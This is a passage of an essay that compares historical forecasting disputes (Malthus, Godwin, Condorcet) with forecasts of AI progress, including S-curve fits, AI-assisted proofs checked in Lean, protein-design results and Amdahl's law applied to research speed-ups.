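| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

After three periods, a 10% measurement error would hide the difference between a ceiling of 100 and no ceiling. The analyst must also estimate the growth rate k from the same data, and a slightly lower k with a much higher ceiling will fit almost as well. Once the slowdown becomes visible, there isn't much time left before the process nears its ceiling. A logistic process goes from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths in a little over six of its original doubling times.

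This assumes that the process is logistic, and it need not be. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that grows at the full exponential rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before the halfway point, even infinitely many perfect measurements would not show how high the ceiling is, and the process may be only one doubling away from it.

Fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the date of the forecast. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have since kept announcing an imminent peak while production went on rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted 14.12 million Covid infections in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

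In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which are task lengths at 50% success like those in Tadepalli's model. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives much less weight to the few longest ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that data alone can't settle which curve is right.

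They also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, an AI's ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. By their estimate, the base model passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning training would reach its own in June 2026. After that, only new breakthroughs could keep growth exponential.

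The next model released was above their simple S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) lists the forecast first among slowdowns that people announced too early, ahead of the repeated predictions that solar installation was about to level off. A single model can discredit one fitted curve, but it can't rule out a higher ceiling. It also doesn't count against the idea of stacked technologies, which Astral Codex Ten illustrates with the airspeed record. The record rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limit and was replaced by the next, until nobody wanted to pay for a successor to the last.

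METR saw no sign of slowing in its data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when researchers fit an S-curve only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. But it also describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because METR has too few tasks that long. If the curve flattened beyond that point, it would be hard to tell whether AI had reached a limit or the test could no longer measure its progress.

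The shape of the growth curve also depends partly on the scale, which measures AI by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They accept that growth is exponential, but they found that tasks that take a human 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved at a constant pace would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down.

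For anyone who doesn't trust models of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten proposes a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the count starts in 2019, the rule gives AI's rapid improvement another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. It falls to about two more years if the count starts in April 2024, when progress on Epoch AI's index changed pace.

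### Eclipses, watches and telescopes

Godwin, by contrast, treated ignorance as a reason for hope. In an appendix to *Political Justice* on health and long life, he imagined telling Europeans in the age of Theseus and Achilles that people would one day predict eclipses and weigh the air. He wrote that they would have found this as incredible as the promise of keeping the human body perpetually young. He concluded that the human mind may be able to attain powers beyond anything we have observed.

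Godwin labelled the appendix conjecture and said that his main argument did not need it. He thought he could glimpse how people might come to live much longer, so he didn't rely only on the fact that earlier advances had once seemed unbelievable. Some movements that start out involuntary come under the control of the will, and he suggested that the circulation of the blood might too. His physiology was poor, but he was right that he needed a mechanism.

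Malthus answered that a savage would be as surprised by a watch as by a perpetual-motion machine. Watches had since become familiar, but the sharpest minds had tried and failed to build a perpetual-motion machine. So we can't judge which marvels are possible by what would surprise the savage. Malthus thought people in 1798 were better judges because they had seen which kinds of effort had succeeded and which had always failed. He granted that many discoveries were completely unexpected, but said that someone who had predicted them without any sign to go on would deserve to be called a prophet, not a philosopher.

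His next example was the telescope, whose limits people had already found. The early makers probably expected longer tubes and larger mirrors to keep improving the view, but experience had shown that very large telescopes had a small field of view, gathered too little light, and magnified atmospheric disturbances along with the stars.

All three obstacles were real, and engineers have overcome them. The largest telescope of Malthus's time, which William Herschel finished in 1789, had a mirror about 1.2 metres across. Mirrors now reach 10 metres and gather about seventy times as much light, and photographic plates and later electronic detectors let astronomers collect light over several hours. In 1930, Bernhard Schmidt built a camera with a very wide field of view.

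The atmosphere was the last of these limits to be overcome. At an ordinary site it blurs a star so much that a huge telescope shows no finer detail than one with a mirror of about 14 centimetres. Malthus was right about this limit for nearly two hundred years. Then, around 1990, astronomers put the Hubble telescope into orbit and began to fit telescopes on the ground with mirrors that change shape many times a second to cancel the blur.

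His other example has held up much better. In the 1840s physicists established that energy is conserved, which rules out perpetual motion in any machine. The air, by contrast, blurred the view only for telescopes that looked up through it and couldn't correct for it. Malthus had inferred both limits from failure, and he could not have known from failure alone which would last.

### Machines that nobody can yet describe

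A similar dispute arose in November 2026. In a video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it baseless to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than humans by 2030. The forecasts assume that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. She argued that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concluded that the idea is purely speculative and that there is no rational basis for concern.

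Her colleague at the institute, Olle Häggström, quoted the remarks and replied that the argument proves too much. Häggström (2026) observes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the argument uses only one fact about smarter-than-human AI, which is that nobody has built it yet. The same reasoning would be grounds to dismiss every future technology, along with the forecasts of economic growth that depend on new technology. He gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

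Häggström is right that Rutherford's mistake, like the Leicestershire sheep, is a counterexample to a general rule, and one is enough to refute it. Hattiangadi has a point that a detailed design would be much better evidence than a hope, but many forecasts rest on something in between. Szilard had a specific idea of how the energy could multiply before he knew of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. Demanding a list of operations is also odd in AI, since companies produce their models by training and can't fully specify how the results work.

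In September, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He says that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't know whether they are possible, but that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". The last claim doesn't follow from the others. Someone who doesn't know how to build a thing can't count the missing steps, so Newport would need independent evidence about what today's methods lack.

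An expert's dismissal of a bold idea may be almost no evidence of whether the idea will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 bold ideas will succeed, and that doubters dismiss 9 in 10 of those that will succeed and 19 in 20 of those that will fail. They then dismiss 90 future successes and 855 future failures. A dismissed idea has a 90 in 945 chance of success, or 9.5%, against 10% before anybody gave an opinion. Stories like Rutherford's can lead people to discount experts who dismiss an idea, or even to take their scorn as a good sign. In this example, it would be reasonable to discount the dismissal but wrong to take it as a good sign.

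The examples of Godwin's ancient Europeans and Rutherford's critics draw attention to the 90 dismissed ideas that succeeded and leave out the 855 that failed. If doubters had better judgement, and dismissed only half of the future successes but still 19 in 20 of the failures, a dismissed idea would have a 5.5% chance of success, and their opinion would deserve some weight. Scorn would count in favour of an idea only if doubters dismissed good ideas more often than bad ones, and one famous blunder can't establish that.

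### Where a ceiling on AI might be

Nobody has found a reason why AI progress should end at human ability, though people sometimes treat it as a natural stopping place. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and sends signals along its nerves at no more than about 120 metres a second. These limits are specific to biological brains. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and programs kept improving until no human could compete with them.

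The best reason to suspect a ceiling near human level is that language models learn mostly from what people have written. This could hold them back wherever nobody can check an answer that goes beyond those writings. But where a computer can check the answer, a model can improve through trial and reward, without human examples to copy. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest program of the time.

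Physics sets limits, and some of them can be calculated. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each simple arithmetic operation, which is more than 200 million times as much. Even if each operation has to erase several thousand bits, chips could in principle become tens of thousands of times more efficient. This limit on efficiency is therefore far away, but that doesn't show how capable AI can get, because more efficient arithmetic doesn't translate directly into ability.

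Someone making Malthus's argument today could name things that AI will never do, such as build a perpetual-motion machine or send a message faster than light. These limits are as certain as Malthus's claim that no carnation will ever grow to the size of a large cabbage, but they don't help forecasters, because no forecast depends on AI passing them.

To refute Amodei's forecast by pointing to a ceiling, a critic would have to show that a century of ordinary progress in biology would reach it. Leng's success with the high-oil maize suggests doing this by finding out what produces the gains and when each source will run out. Forecasters can already do part of this for AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, those who model the field in detail think companies can keep increasing computing power at the present rate for another few years. They are much less sure how long researchers will keep finding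 new kinds of training data, and nobody has a good theory of why larger models keep getting better.

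## From mathematics to the other sciences

Progress in mathematics is weak evidence that medicine or government will progress too, unless whatever produced it also works in those fields. Condorcet thought the method would carry over. Astronomy and mechanics had become reliable by using calculation and exact terms, and he expected any science that adopted both to become nearly as reliable. AI forecasters rely on intelligence instead, arguing that a system able to prove hard theorems might also find drugs and solve economic problems.

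### Calculation and a universal language

In *Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of the *Sketch*, Condorcet called probability theory "the only means" of giving the moral and political sciences "an almost mathematical precision". He could point to one success, its use in planning support for families that lost their whole income when a labourer died or grew too old to work. He wanted to protect them by "setting chance against chance". Many people would pay into a common fund, and the savings of those who died early would support those who lived long. The same arrangement could provide for widows and orphans.

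Insurance of this kind does come close to mathematical certainty. If 10,000 members each have a 2% chance of dying in a given year, the fund can expect 200 deaths, and in about 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between 172 and 228. But the calculation depends on long registers of deaths, members who don't all die of the same cause at once, and an outcome nobody disputes. Few questions about wages, wars or constitutions meet similar conditions.

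Condorcet also wanted a universal language of science, written in signs like those of algebra. Each sign would stand for one well-defined object, idea or operation, and students would learn it together with the thing it stood for. Readers of every nation could then follow the same text. He expected the language to "render error almost impossible" in every science.

He acknowledged the obstacles more openly than his critics admitted. He wrote that certainty would come only "as far as nature will admit", that the use of probability was still in its "first rudiments", and that anyone who tried to extend the language would be humbled by having to admit how few precise ideas people have.

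A further obstacle, which Condorcet didn't mention, is that most sciences can be wrong about the facts even if an exact language prevents mistakes in reasoning. French chemists led by Antoine Lavoisier had carried out something like his plan in 1787, when they renamed substances after their ingredients. The new names helped chemistry a great deal. One of them was "oxygen", from the Greek for "acid-maker", because Lavoisier believed that all acids contained it. In 1810 Humphry Davy showed by experiment that the acid now called hydrochloric contains no oxygen, which more careful language could not have revealed.

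### Malthus's charge of intoxication

Malthus thought his opponents were suffering from "a kind of mental intoxication", perhaps brought on by the great discoveries of the time. In his view, they "confounded subjects where no real progress could be proved" with subjects where everyone acknowledged progress. He was thinking mainly of Condorcet's hopes for the human body.

Whether Condorcet was giddy has no bearing on whether he was right. Malthus's distinction between the two kinds of subject is more useful, because it turns his demand for an actual trend into a rule that we should expect progress in the fields that have already progressed. The rule worked well for several decades. Alessandro Volta announced the electric battery in 1800, and in 1807 Davy used one to isolate potassium and sodium. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 how to generate a current with a moving magnet, and in 1846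 astronomers found the planet Neptune almost exactly where mathematicians had calculated it would be.

Medicine moved far more slowly. Doctors went on bleeding patients for most ailments. In 1835 Pierre Louis in Paris published a count of 77 pneumonia patients which suggested that early bleeding did much less good than his colleagues believed. Condorcet had recommended this kind of counting four decades earlier. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Deaths fell from about one mother in ten to about one in fifty, but many doctors still rejected his explanation. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, but doctors had no effective drug for most bacterial infections until the 1930s and 1940s.

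Smallpox was the great exception. Edward Jenner published his account of vaccination in 1798, the same year as Malthus's *Essay*. He had inoculated a boy with cowpox, a mild disease, and some weeks later with smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Doctors were already giving people mild cases of smallpox on purpose to protect them from worse ones, so Jenner had an accepted test. The test gave a clear result in a few weeks, and he didn't need to know what caused the disease.

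Malthus's rule could not have predicted vaccination, because it considers only past progress. It also can't be used to predict when a slow field will speed up, as medicine eventually did. Condorcet wrote about ages, so a lag of a century and a half barely weakens his argument, but a modern forecast of results within ten years would be wrong if a field lagged for twenty.

### Proofs that a machine can check

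In November 2026 AI settled three famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science within five days. One was the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which states that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a known set of exceptions. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof with the help of Claude and released it on 20 November. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge posted a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

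On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson describes the result in a blog post from that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

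A day later OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The proof shows that the best possible method takes about n^2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is a thousandth as many steps, ignoring constant factors that may be very large. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

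Mathematicians usually take a long time to accept such results. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts were not satisfied until about 2006. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was accepted in one day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library. Several checking programs written by different programmers then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two of them took 3 minutes 15 seconds and 27 minutes 42 seconds on a large server.

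This kind of checking still has two weak points. First, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the ordinary numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Condorcet's difficulty about precise ideas thus arises even in mathematics, the field that has the most of them. Second, the checking programs can contain bugs, and in 2026 AI became very good at finding these. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes responding by writing a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. His checker was the faster of the two that Sutherland timed.

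Mathematics moved first mainly because computers can check proofs quickly. Suppose an AI gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts. Even if every attempt were as long as the Riemann proof, the faster program could check all thousand in a row in 54 hours, and nobody would have to read the 999 failures. The same checks can also supply the rewards for training the AI. Finished proofs are also easy to reuse. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how a workshop added the steps in the proof of an old theorem about primes to Lean's library, where any later proof can use them.

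Mathematicians' habits are changing too. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions that the mathematician Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. But a proof that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Lean could check a proof that P differs from NP just as readily, though nobody has found one.

### Proteins that somebody has to make

On the day it published the matrix result, OpenAI also reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. According to its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of the five targets. Specialised programs then filled in the amino acids and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026),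 a Chinese news report, gives the results: a laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each target.

RFdiffusion, a program built for this job, succeeded 19% of the time in its original paper, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments were separate. GPT-6 did much better when it started from a working protein. It wrote 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the sequences bound (70%). It also redesigned 272 fragments of antibodies used as medicines, and 179 still bound the target (66%).

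If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 26 of them to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 19%, it needs 15. Either number fits easily into a single batch, so a model with a higher success rate would save some materials but hardly any time. A faster model would not shorten the time needed to make and measure the proteins. Once a protein binds, researchers still have to find out whether it is stable, reaches the right tissue and does any good there before clinical trials can begin.

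OpenAI also has an internal model that beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature. The model's pass rate was 43.7%, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. MotifBench scores designs by computer, though, and these designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory, so nobody knows how much of the lead would remain there.

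### What lets speed carry over

Research in any field is a cycle of proposing an answer, testing it and using the result to propose a better one. AI can make proposing very fast, so whether the whole cycle speeds up depends mostly on how fast testing can be done.

A check has to be easy to run and has to measure what matters. Lean's proof checker meets both conditions, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. Testing whether a drug candidate binds to its target is fairly easy, but it doesn't measure whether the drug makes patients well.

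Existing data can sometimes replace new experiments. AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because researchers had spent about fifty years determining some 170,000 of them by experiment and storing them in a public database. Few parts of biology have a comparable dataset. Asimov Press' *AI for Science* describes how scientists upload millions of new DNA and protein sequences every year, but a sequence alone doesn't reveal what a molecule does in a living cell. Amodei grants that biology is short of clean data, in which one effect can be isolated from thousands of others. He mentions his own protein measurements, which didn't show which types of cell the proteins came from.

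The remaining question is how long experiments take. Cells take days to grow, and animals take months or years to fall ill or recover. A researcher who needs each result before planning the next test can't save time by running many tests at once. A thousand two-week experiments, run one after another, would take about 38 years.

Weather forecasting does well on all these counts, though it deals with the physical world. Meteorologists have detailed records going back decades, and they can test a new method at once by having it forecast a past year that was not used to develop it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of these records, beat the best conventional system on about 90% of the measures compared. Condorcet was right that the study of the weather would gain from more observations. But GraphCast is a specialised program, so its success is better evidence about weather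 forecasting than about what a general AI can do.

A drug to slow human ageing is close to the opposite case. Its effect on lifespan takes decades to appear, and even laboratory mice live for two or three years. Researchers hope that chemical signs of ageing in the blood will give an earlier answer, but they would still have to follow people for a long time to learn whether a drug that improves those signs also lengthens life. Amodei himself says that research on ageing needs a faster way to learn from each attempt.

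Economic development is harder still, for a different reason. There are about 200 countries, and none can rerun the last thirty years with a different policy. Economists can run trials on smaller questions, such as what happens when poor families receive cash, and these take a year or two. On the large questions, they have few cases and disagree a lot about what counts as success. The social sciences are the ones Condorcet most wanted to make exact, and an AI that can prove theorems has no obvious advantage in them.

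### New ways to measure

Amodei replies that critics picture AI as a tool for analysing data, whose results can be no better than the data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that also plans experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods of measurement. If AI can do this, it could also work on making biology's slow and costly tests faster and cheaper.

History gives him some support. Markov Bio traces the history of biomedical research through its experimental tools, arguing that they limit which concepts scientists can form. DNA sequencing is one tool that has improved enormously. An OpenAI paper puts the cost of the first essentially complete human genome at roughly $3 billion and the cost today at a few hundred dollars, a fall of seven orders of magnitude. Noahpinion's *We’re entering a golden age of engineering biology* expects AI, laboratory automation and gene editing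 to make experiments in general cheaper too. They are expensive now because living systems are so hard to predict.

CRISPR is weaker support for Amodei's argument than he suggests. In 1987 biologists noticed a strange repeated pattern in a bacterium's DNA but did not know what it was for. In 2005 researchers reported that pieces of DNA between the repeats matched viruses, which they could see only because others had by then sequenced those viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection, and a 2012 paper turned it into an editing tool. Much of the 25-year delay was therefore a wait for data. A brilliant biologist in 1990 could not have done much to shorten it, though one in 2007 might have saved several years.

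Amodei also says that discoveries come late because the scientific community fails to support promising work, and gives mRNA vaccines as an example. More talent in the laboratory would not correct this failure of judgement by the people who award funding and posts. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker similarly argues that faster discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence.

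Researchers could test the claim about talent by training a model only on papers published up to 2007 and asking it for new methods of changing genes. If CRISPR came near the top of a short list, that would be good evidence that biology was short of ingenuity, but finding it somewhere in a list of ten thousand would not be, because somebody would have had to try the others.

For present-day AI, the most convincing evidence would be a measuring technique devised by an AI that other laboratories chose to adopt because it gave them answers sooner. Failing that, OpenAI could have one laboratory test its internal model's designs and RFdiffusion's designs for the same targets. The internal model passes MotifBench about 1.6 times as often as RFdiffusion. If its proteins also bound about 1.6 times as often, biologists would have some reason to replace part of the laboratory work with computational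 tests, and protein design would become a little more like mathematics.

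## Scarcity and the factor that grows slowly

A laboratory that gets its ideas from AI still has to wait for its cells to grow. Cell growth is then a limiting factor, an input that does not speed up with the others and so sets the pace of the whole. Malthus's main argument against perfectibility was that food would always be such a factor. Even if knowledge grew as fast as Condorcet hoped, he thought, most people would still be poor because harvests could not keep up with births.

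### Two series

Malthus began with two postulates, that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is now. Godwin had conjectured that this passion might one day die out. Malthus replied that it seemed as strong as it had been four thousand years earlier, so there was no decline to extrapolate.

He then compared the growth of population with the growth of food. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married early, the population had doubled in 25 years, and he took this as the rate of unchecked population growth. He had no such measurement for food. He supposed that Britain, with the best possible policy, might double its harvest in the first 25 years, but thought that a second doubling in the next 25 would contradict everything known about land. At most, he thought, the harvest might grow every 25 years by an amount equal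 to the present harvest.

The world's population would then grow as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 while food grew as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After 225 years, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. Malthus's argument about sheep was that improvement must have a limit, but this argument allows food production to grow forever, beyond any given amount.

Malthus knew that the 512 could never exist, since people can't live on food that nobody has grown, and his forecast was about what would keep the number down. When food becomes plentiful, he reasoned, couples marry earlier and have more children. There are soon more labourers than the work requires, so wages fall while food prices rise. Young people put off marrying, and population stops growing. Meanwhile, farmers use the cheap labour to break new ground until food is plentiful and the cycle restarts. Every gain in living standards therefore undoes itself,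 and population is held down by misery, such as hunger and disease, or by vice, such as war and sexual practices he considered immoral.

To test Godwin's ideal society, Malthus imagined Britain with all its misery and vice removed and its property shared equally. In fifty years the population would grow from seven million to 28 million, but there would be food for only 21 million. Neighbours would start to hide corn from one another, and they would soon bring back private property and marriage to keep order.

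### Condorcet, Godwin and moral restraint

Condorcet had described the same danger in the *Sketch*, including an endless "oscillation between good and evil". He expected farmers to feed more people from less ground, and he wondered how far people might learn to turn "the elements of life" into food. If a limit did arrive, he thought, people would have learned by then to have fewer children.

Malthus accepted Condorcet's description of the oscillation but disputed its date, arguing that it had been going on for as long as anyone had written history. He claimed not to understand how people would limit births, then guessed that Condorcet meant either promiscuity or "something else as unnatural". He thus rejected contraception as immoral, and never argued that it would fail. He also attacked Condorcet's insurance funds with a prediction that anyone can now test. If every man were sure of a comfortable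 provision for a family, he wrote, almost every man would have one, and population would rise rapidly.

In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), Godwin accepted both of Malthus's ratios "in their full extent" and called them a valuable addition to political economy. He denied only that misery and vice were the sole checks on population. He pointed out that people in England already asked themselves how they would support children before they married, and he thought a more equal society would have more of this prudence. He also worked out how much restraint a steady population would require. Two surviving children per couple keep a population steady. About a third of children died young, so each couple could have three. Because some people never marry and some marriages are childless, he thought couples who had children could have four.

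He considered the exposure of infants in ancient Greece and abortion in Ceylon better checks on population than misery and vice, though he hoped no society would need them again.

In the second edition of the *Essay*, in 1803, Malthus added a third check on population, "moral restraint", by which he meant putting off marriage until one can support a family and living chastely in the meantime. In 1798 he had observed that foresight delays marriage, but claimed that the delay almost always leads to vice. By adding the new check, he conceded most of what Godwin had asked for. If people can limit births without misery or vice, scarcity no longer proves that a happy society must collapse. The dispute is then about how many people will exercise restraint, and Malthus doubted that many would. By the fourth edition, in 1807, he had given Godwin's reply its own chapter.

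Godwin then withdrew his concession. In his long 1820 book *Of Population*, he wrote that Malthus's theory was "evidently founded upon nothing". Reisman (2024), in *William Godwin and Thomas Robert Malthus*, suggests that Godwin may have been disappointed that the 1817 edition of the *Essay* replaced most of the passages about him with a discussion of the reformer Robert Owen. Godwin now argued that American couples had no more children than European couples, who averaged no more than four births, and that immigration accounted for America's population growth.

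This was a much weaker reply than his first. The population of the United States rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 9.6 million in 1820, and historians estimate that about a quarter of a million immigrants arrived in roughly that period. American women were having about seven children each, and the population kept doubling every 23 years or so until 1860. Godwin also held that England's population was stationary, although the two censuses he printed show a rise of 14% between 1801 and 1811. He accused Malthus of relying too much on deduction, but Malthus was right about the facts in America.

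### The score in 2023

The two and a quarter centuries in Malthus's example ended in 2023. His illustrative starting population of one billion is close to the true figure for 1798, so his series can be compared directly with the actual population in billions.

| Year | Malthus: population if unchecked | Malthus: number that food could support | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1798 | 1 | 1 | about 1.0 |
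| 1898 | 16 | 5 | about 1.6 |
| 1948 | 64 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 1973 | 128 | 8 | 3.9 |
| 1998 | 256 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 512 | 10 | 8.1 |

The last figure in Malthus's food column is close to the truth, though only by accident. The world feeds eight times as many people as in 1798, and feeds most of them better, so total food output has probably grown about tenfold or somewhat more. But for a century and a half food output grew more slowly than he allowed, and then it grew much faster. He thought even the most enthusiastic speculator could not suppose that the world would feed more than one extra billion people every 25 years. In each of the last two 25-year periods, it has added 2.1 billion people and fed them. Since 1961 the food available per person has risen from about 2,200 to about 3,000 kilocalories a day.

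His forecast about births failed more completely. Worldwide, women had about five children each in 1950 and about 2.3 in 2023. More than half of all countries are now below the rate of about 2.1 that keeps a population steady where few children die, and South Korea was at 0.72 in 2023. The decline began in Condorcet's France, during Malthus's lifetime. His postulate about the passion between the sexes may well be true, but with contraception, passion no longer has to lead to births. He also predicted that security would raise births, but birth rates are low in nearly all the countries with generous pensions and welfare. These countries are also richer and better schooled, so the pensions and welfare may not be the cause.

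Economic historians estimate that three-quarters or more of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1820, though the figures are rough and researchers draw the poverty line in different ways. Today the share is about one in ten, by the World Bank's line of $3 a day. The number of extremely poor people was roughly 800 million in 1820, peaked at more than two billion around 1990, and is now roughly 800 million again.

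The United Nations estimated that 673 million people, about one in twelve, were still undernourished in 2024. But the world's food supply of 3,000 kilocalories per person per day is more than the average person needs, so this hunger comes from poverty and war, not a world shortage of food. Godwin made the same point in 1820, when he wrote that the harvest of England and Wales would be more than enough for everyone there if it were shared equally.

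Malthus described earlier centuries better than later ones. The mechanism he found was real, but it was about to stop operating in England. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Over the next hundred years or so, the real wages of labourers roughly doubled, because there was more land for each survivor. When the population recovered in the sixteenth century, wages fell back.

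Malthus's errors about food and population both mattered. If food output had grown as it did after 1961, but population had doubled every 25 years from its 1961 level of about 3.1 billion, there would have been about 17 billion people in 2023, with some 1,400 kilocalories a day each, a starvation diet for an adult. Better farming alone would only have delayed the shortage, as Malthus said it would.

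### From manure to ammonia

Malthus saw that ploughing up English pasture to grow grain instead of meat might fail to feed more people, because the soil produced little without manure, and manure came from the cattle that lived on the pasture. Manure was therefore the limiting factor in his account, though he didn't know the chemistry. Crops need nitrogen in a form that their roots can absorb, and manure was one of the main sources.

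Godwin answered in 1820 with examples of better farming. Thomas Coke's estate in Norfolk had once been some of the worst land in the country, renting at three shillings an acre. After forty years of improvement, its rental had risen tenfold, its population had tripled, and it had pulled down its poorhouse because nobody needed it. Coke's land gave five or six quarters of wheat to the acre, while farmers in fertile Shropshire and Cheshire averaged two, or a little over one tonne per hectare. Godwin also wanted people to turn pasture into ploughed fields, and then fields into gardens dug by spade, since gardens yield far more. He admitted that this would take more manual labour at first, but expected machines to do the work later.

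He believed, almost certainly wrongly, that farmers could easily feed thirty times the world's population with the methods of 1820. He also had hopes for the sea, because he thought that no catch, however large, would noticeably reduce the next season's salmon. The world's catch of wild sea fish stopped growing around 1990, and about a third of fish stocks are overfished.

The solution came from chemistry, as Condorcet had half guessed. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating nations would run short of bread unless someone learned to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber did so in the laboratory in 1909 by combining it with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch had a factory running by 1913. Plant breeders later produced short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could carry heavy ears without falling over, which let farmers use much more fertilizer. English fields now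 yield about 8 tonnes of wheat per hectare, or fifteen quarters per acre, and synthetic nitrogen helps grow food for roughly half the world's people.

Malthus's central mistake about farming was to think that knowledge could help food production grow but never transform that growth. Yet he was right about how much one scarce input can matter, because the other improvements of the nineteenth century could not have fed 8 billion people without synthetic nitrogen. Working around the shortage was also slow. Crookes identified the problem eleven years before Haber solved it, but most of the world's farmers did not use synthetic fertilizer in quantity until after 1945.

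### The slowest necessary part

Food stopped being the limiting factor in rich countries, but the reasoning applies to anything that needs several inputs at once. Suppose that a project consists of work that can be sped up and work that can't. Let s be the share of the time that goes on the slow part, and let k be the speed-up of the rest. If the project used to take one year, it now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so

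total speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped. With s = 0.3 and k = 10, the total speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. However large k becomes, the total speedup cannot exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Highest possible total |
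|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

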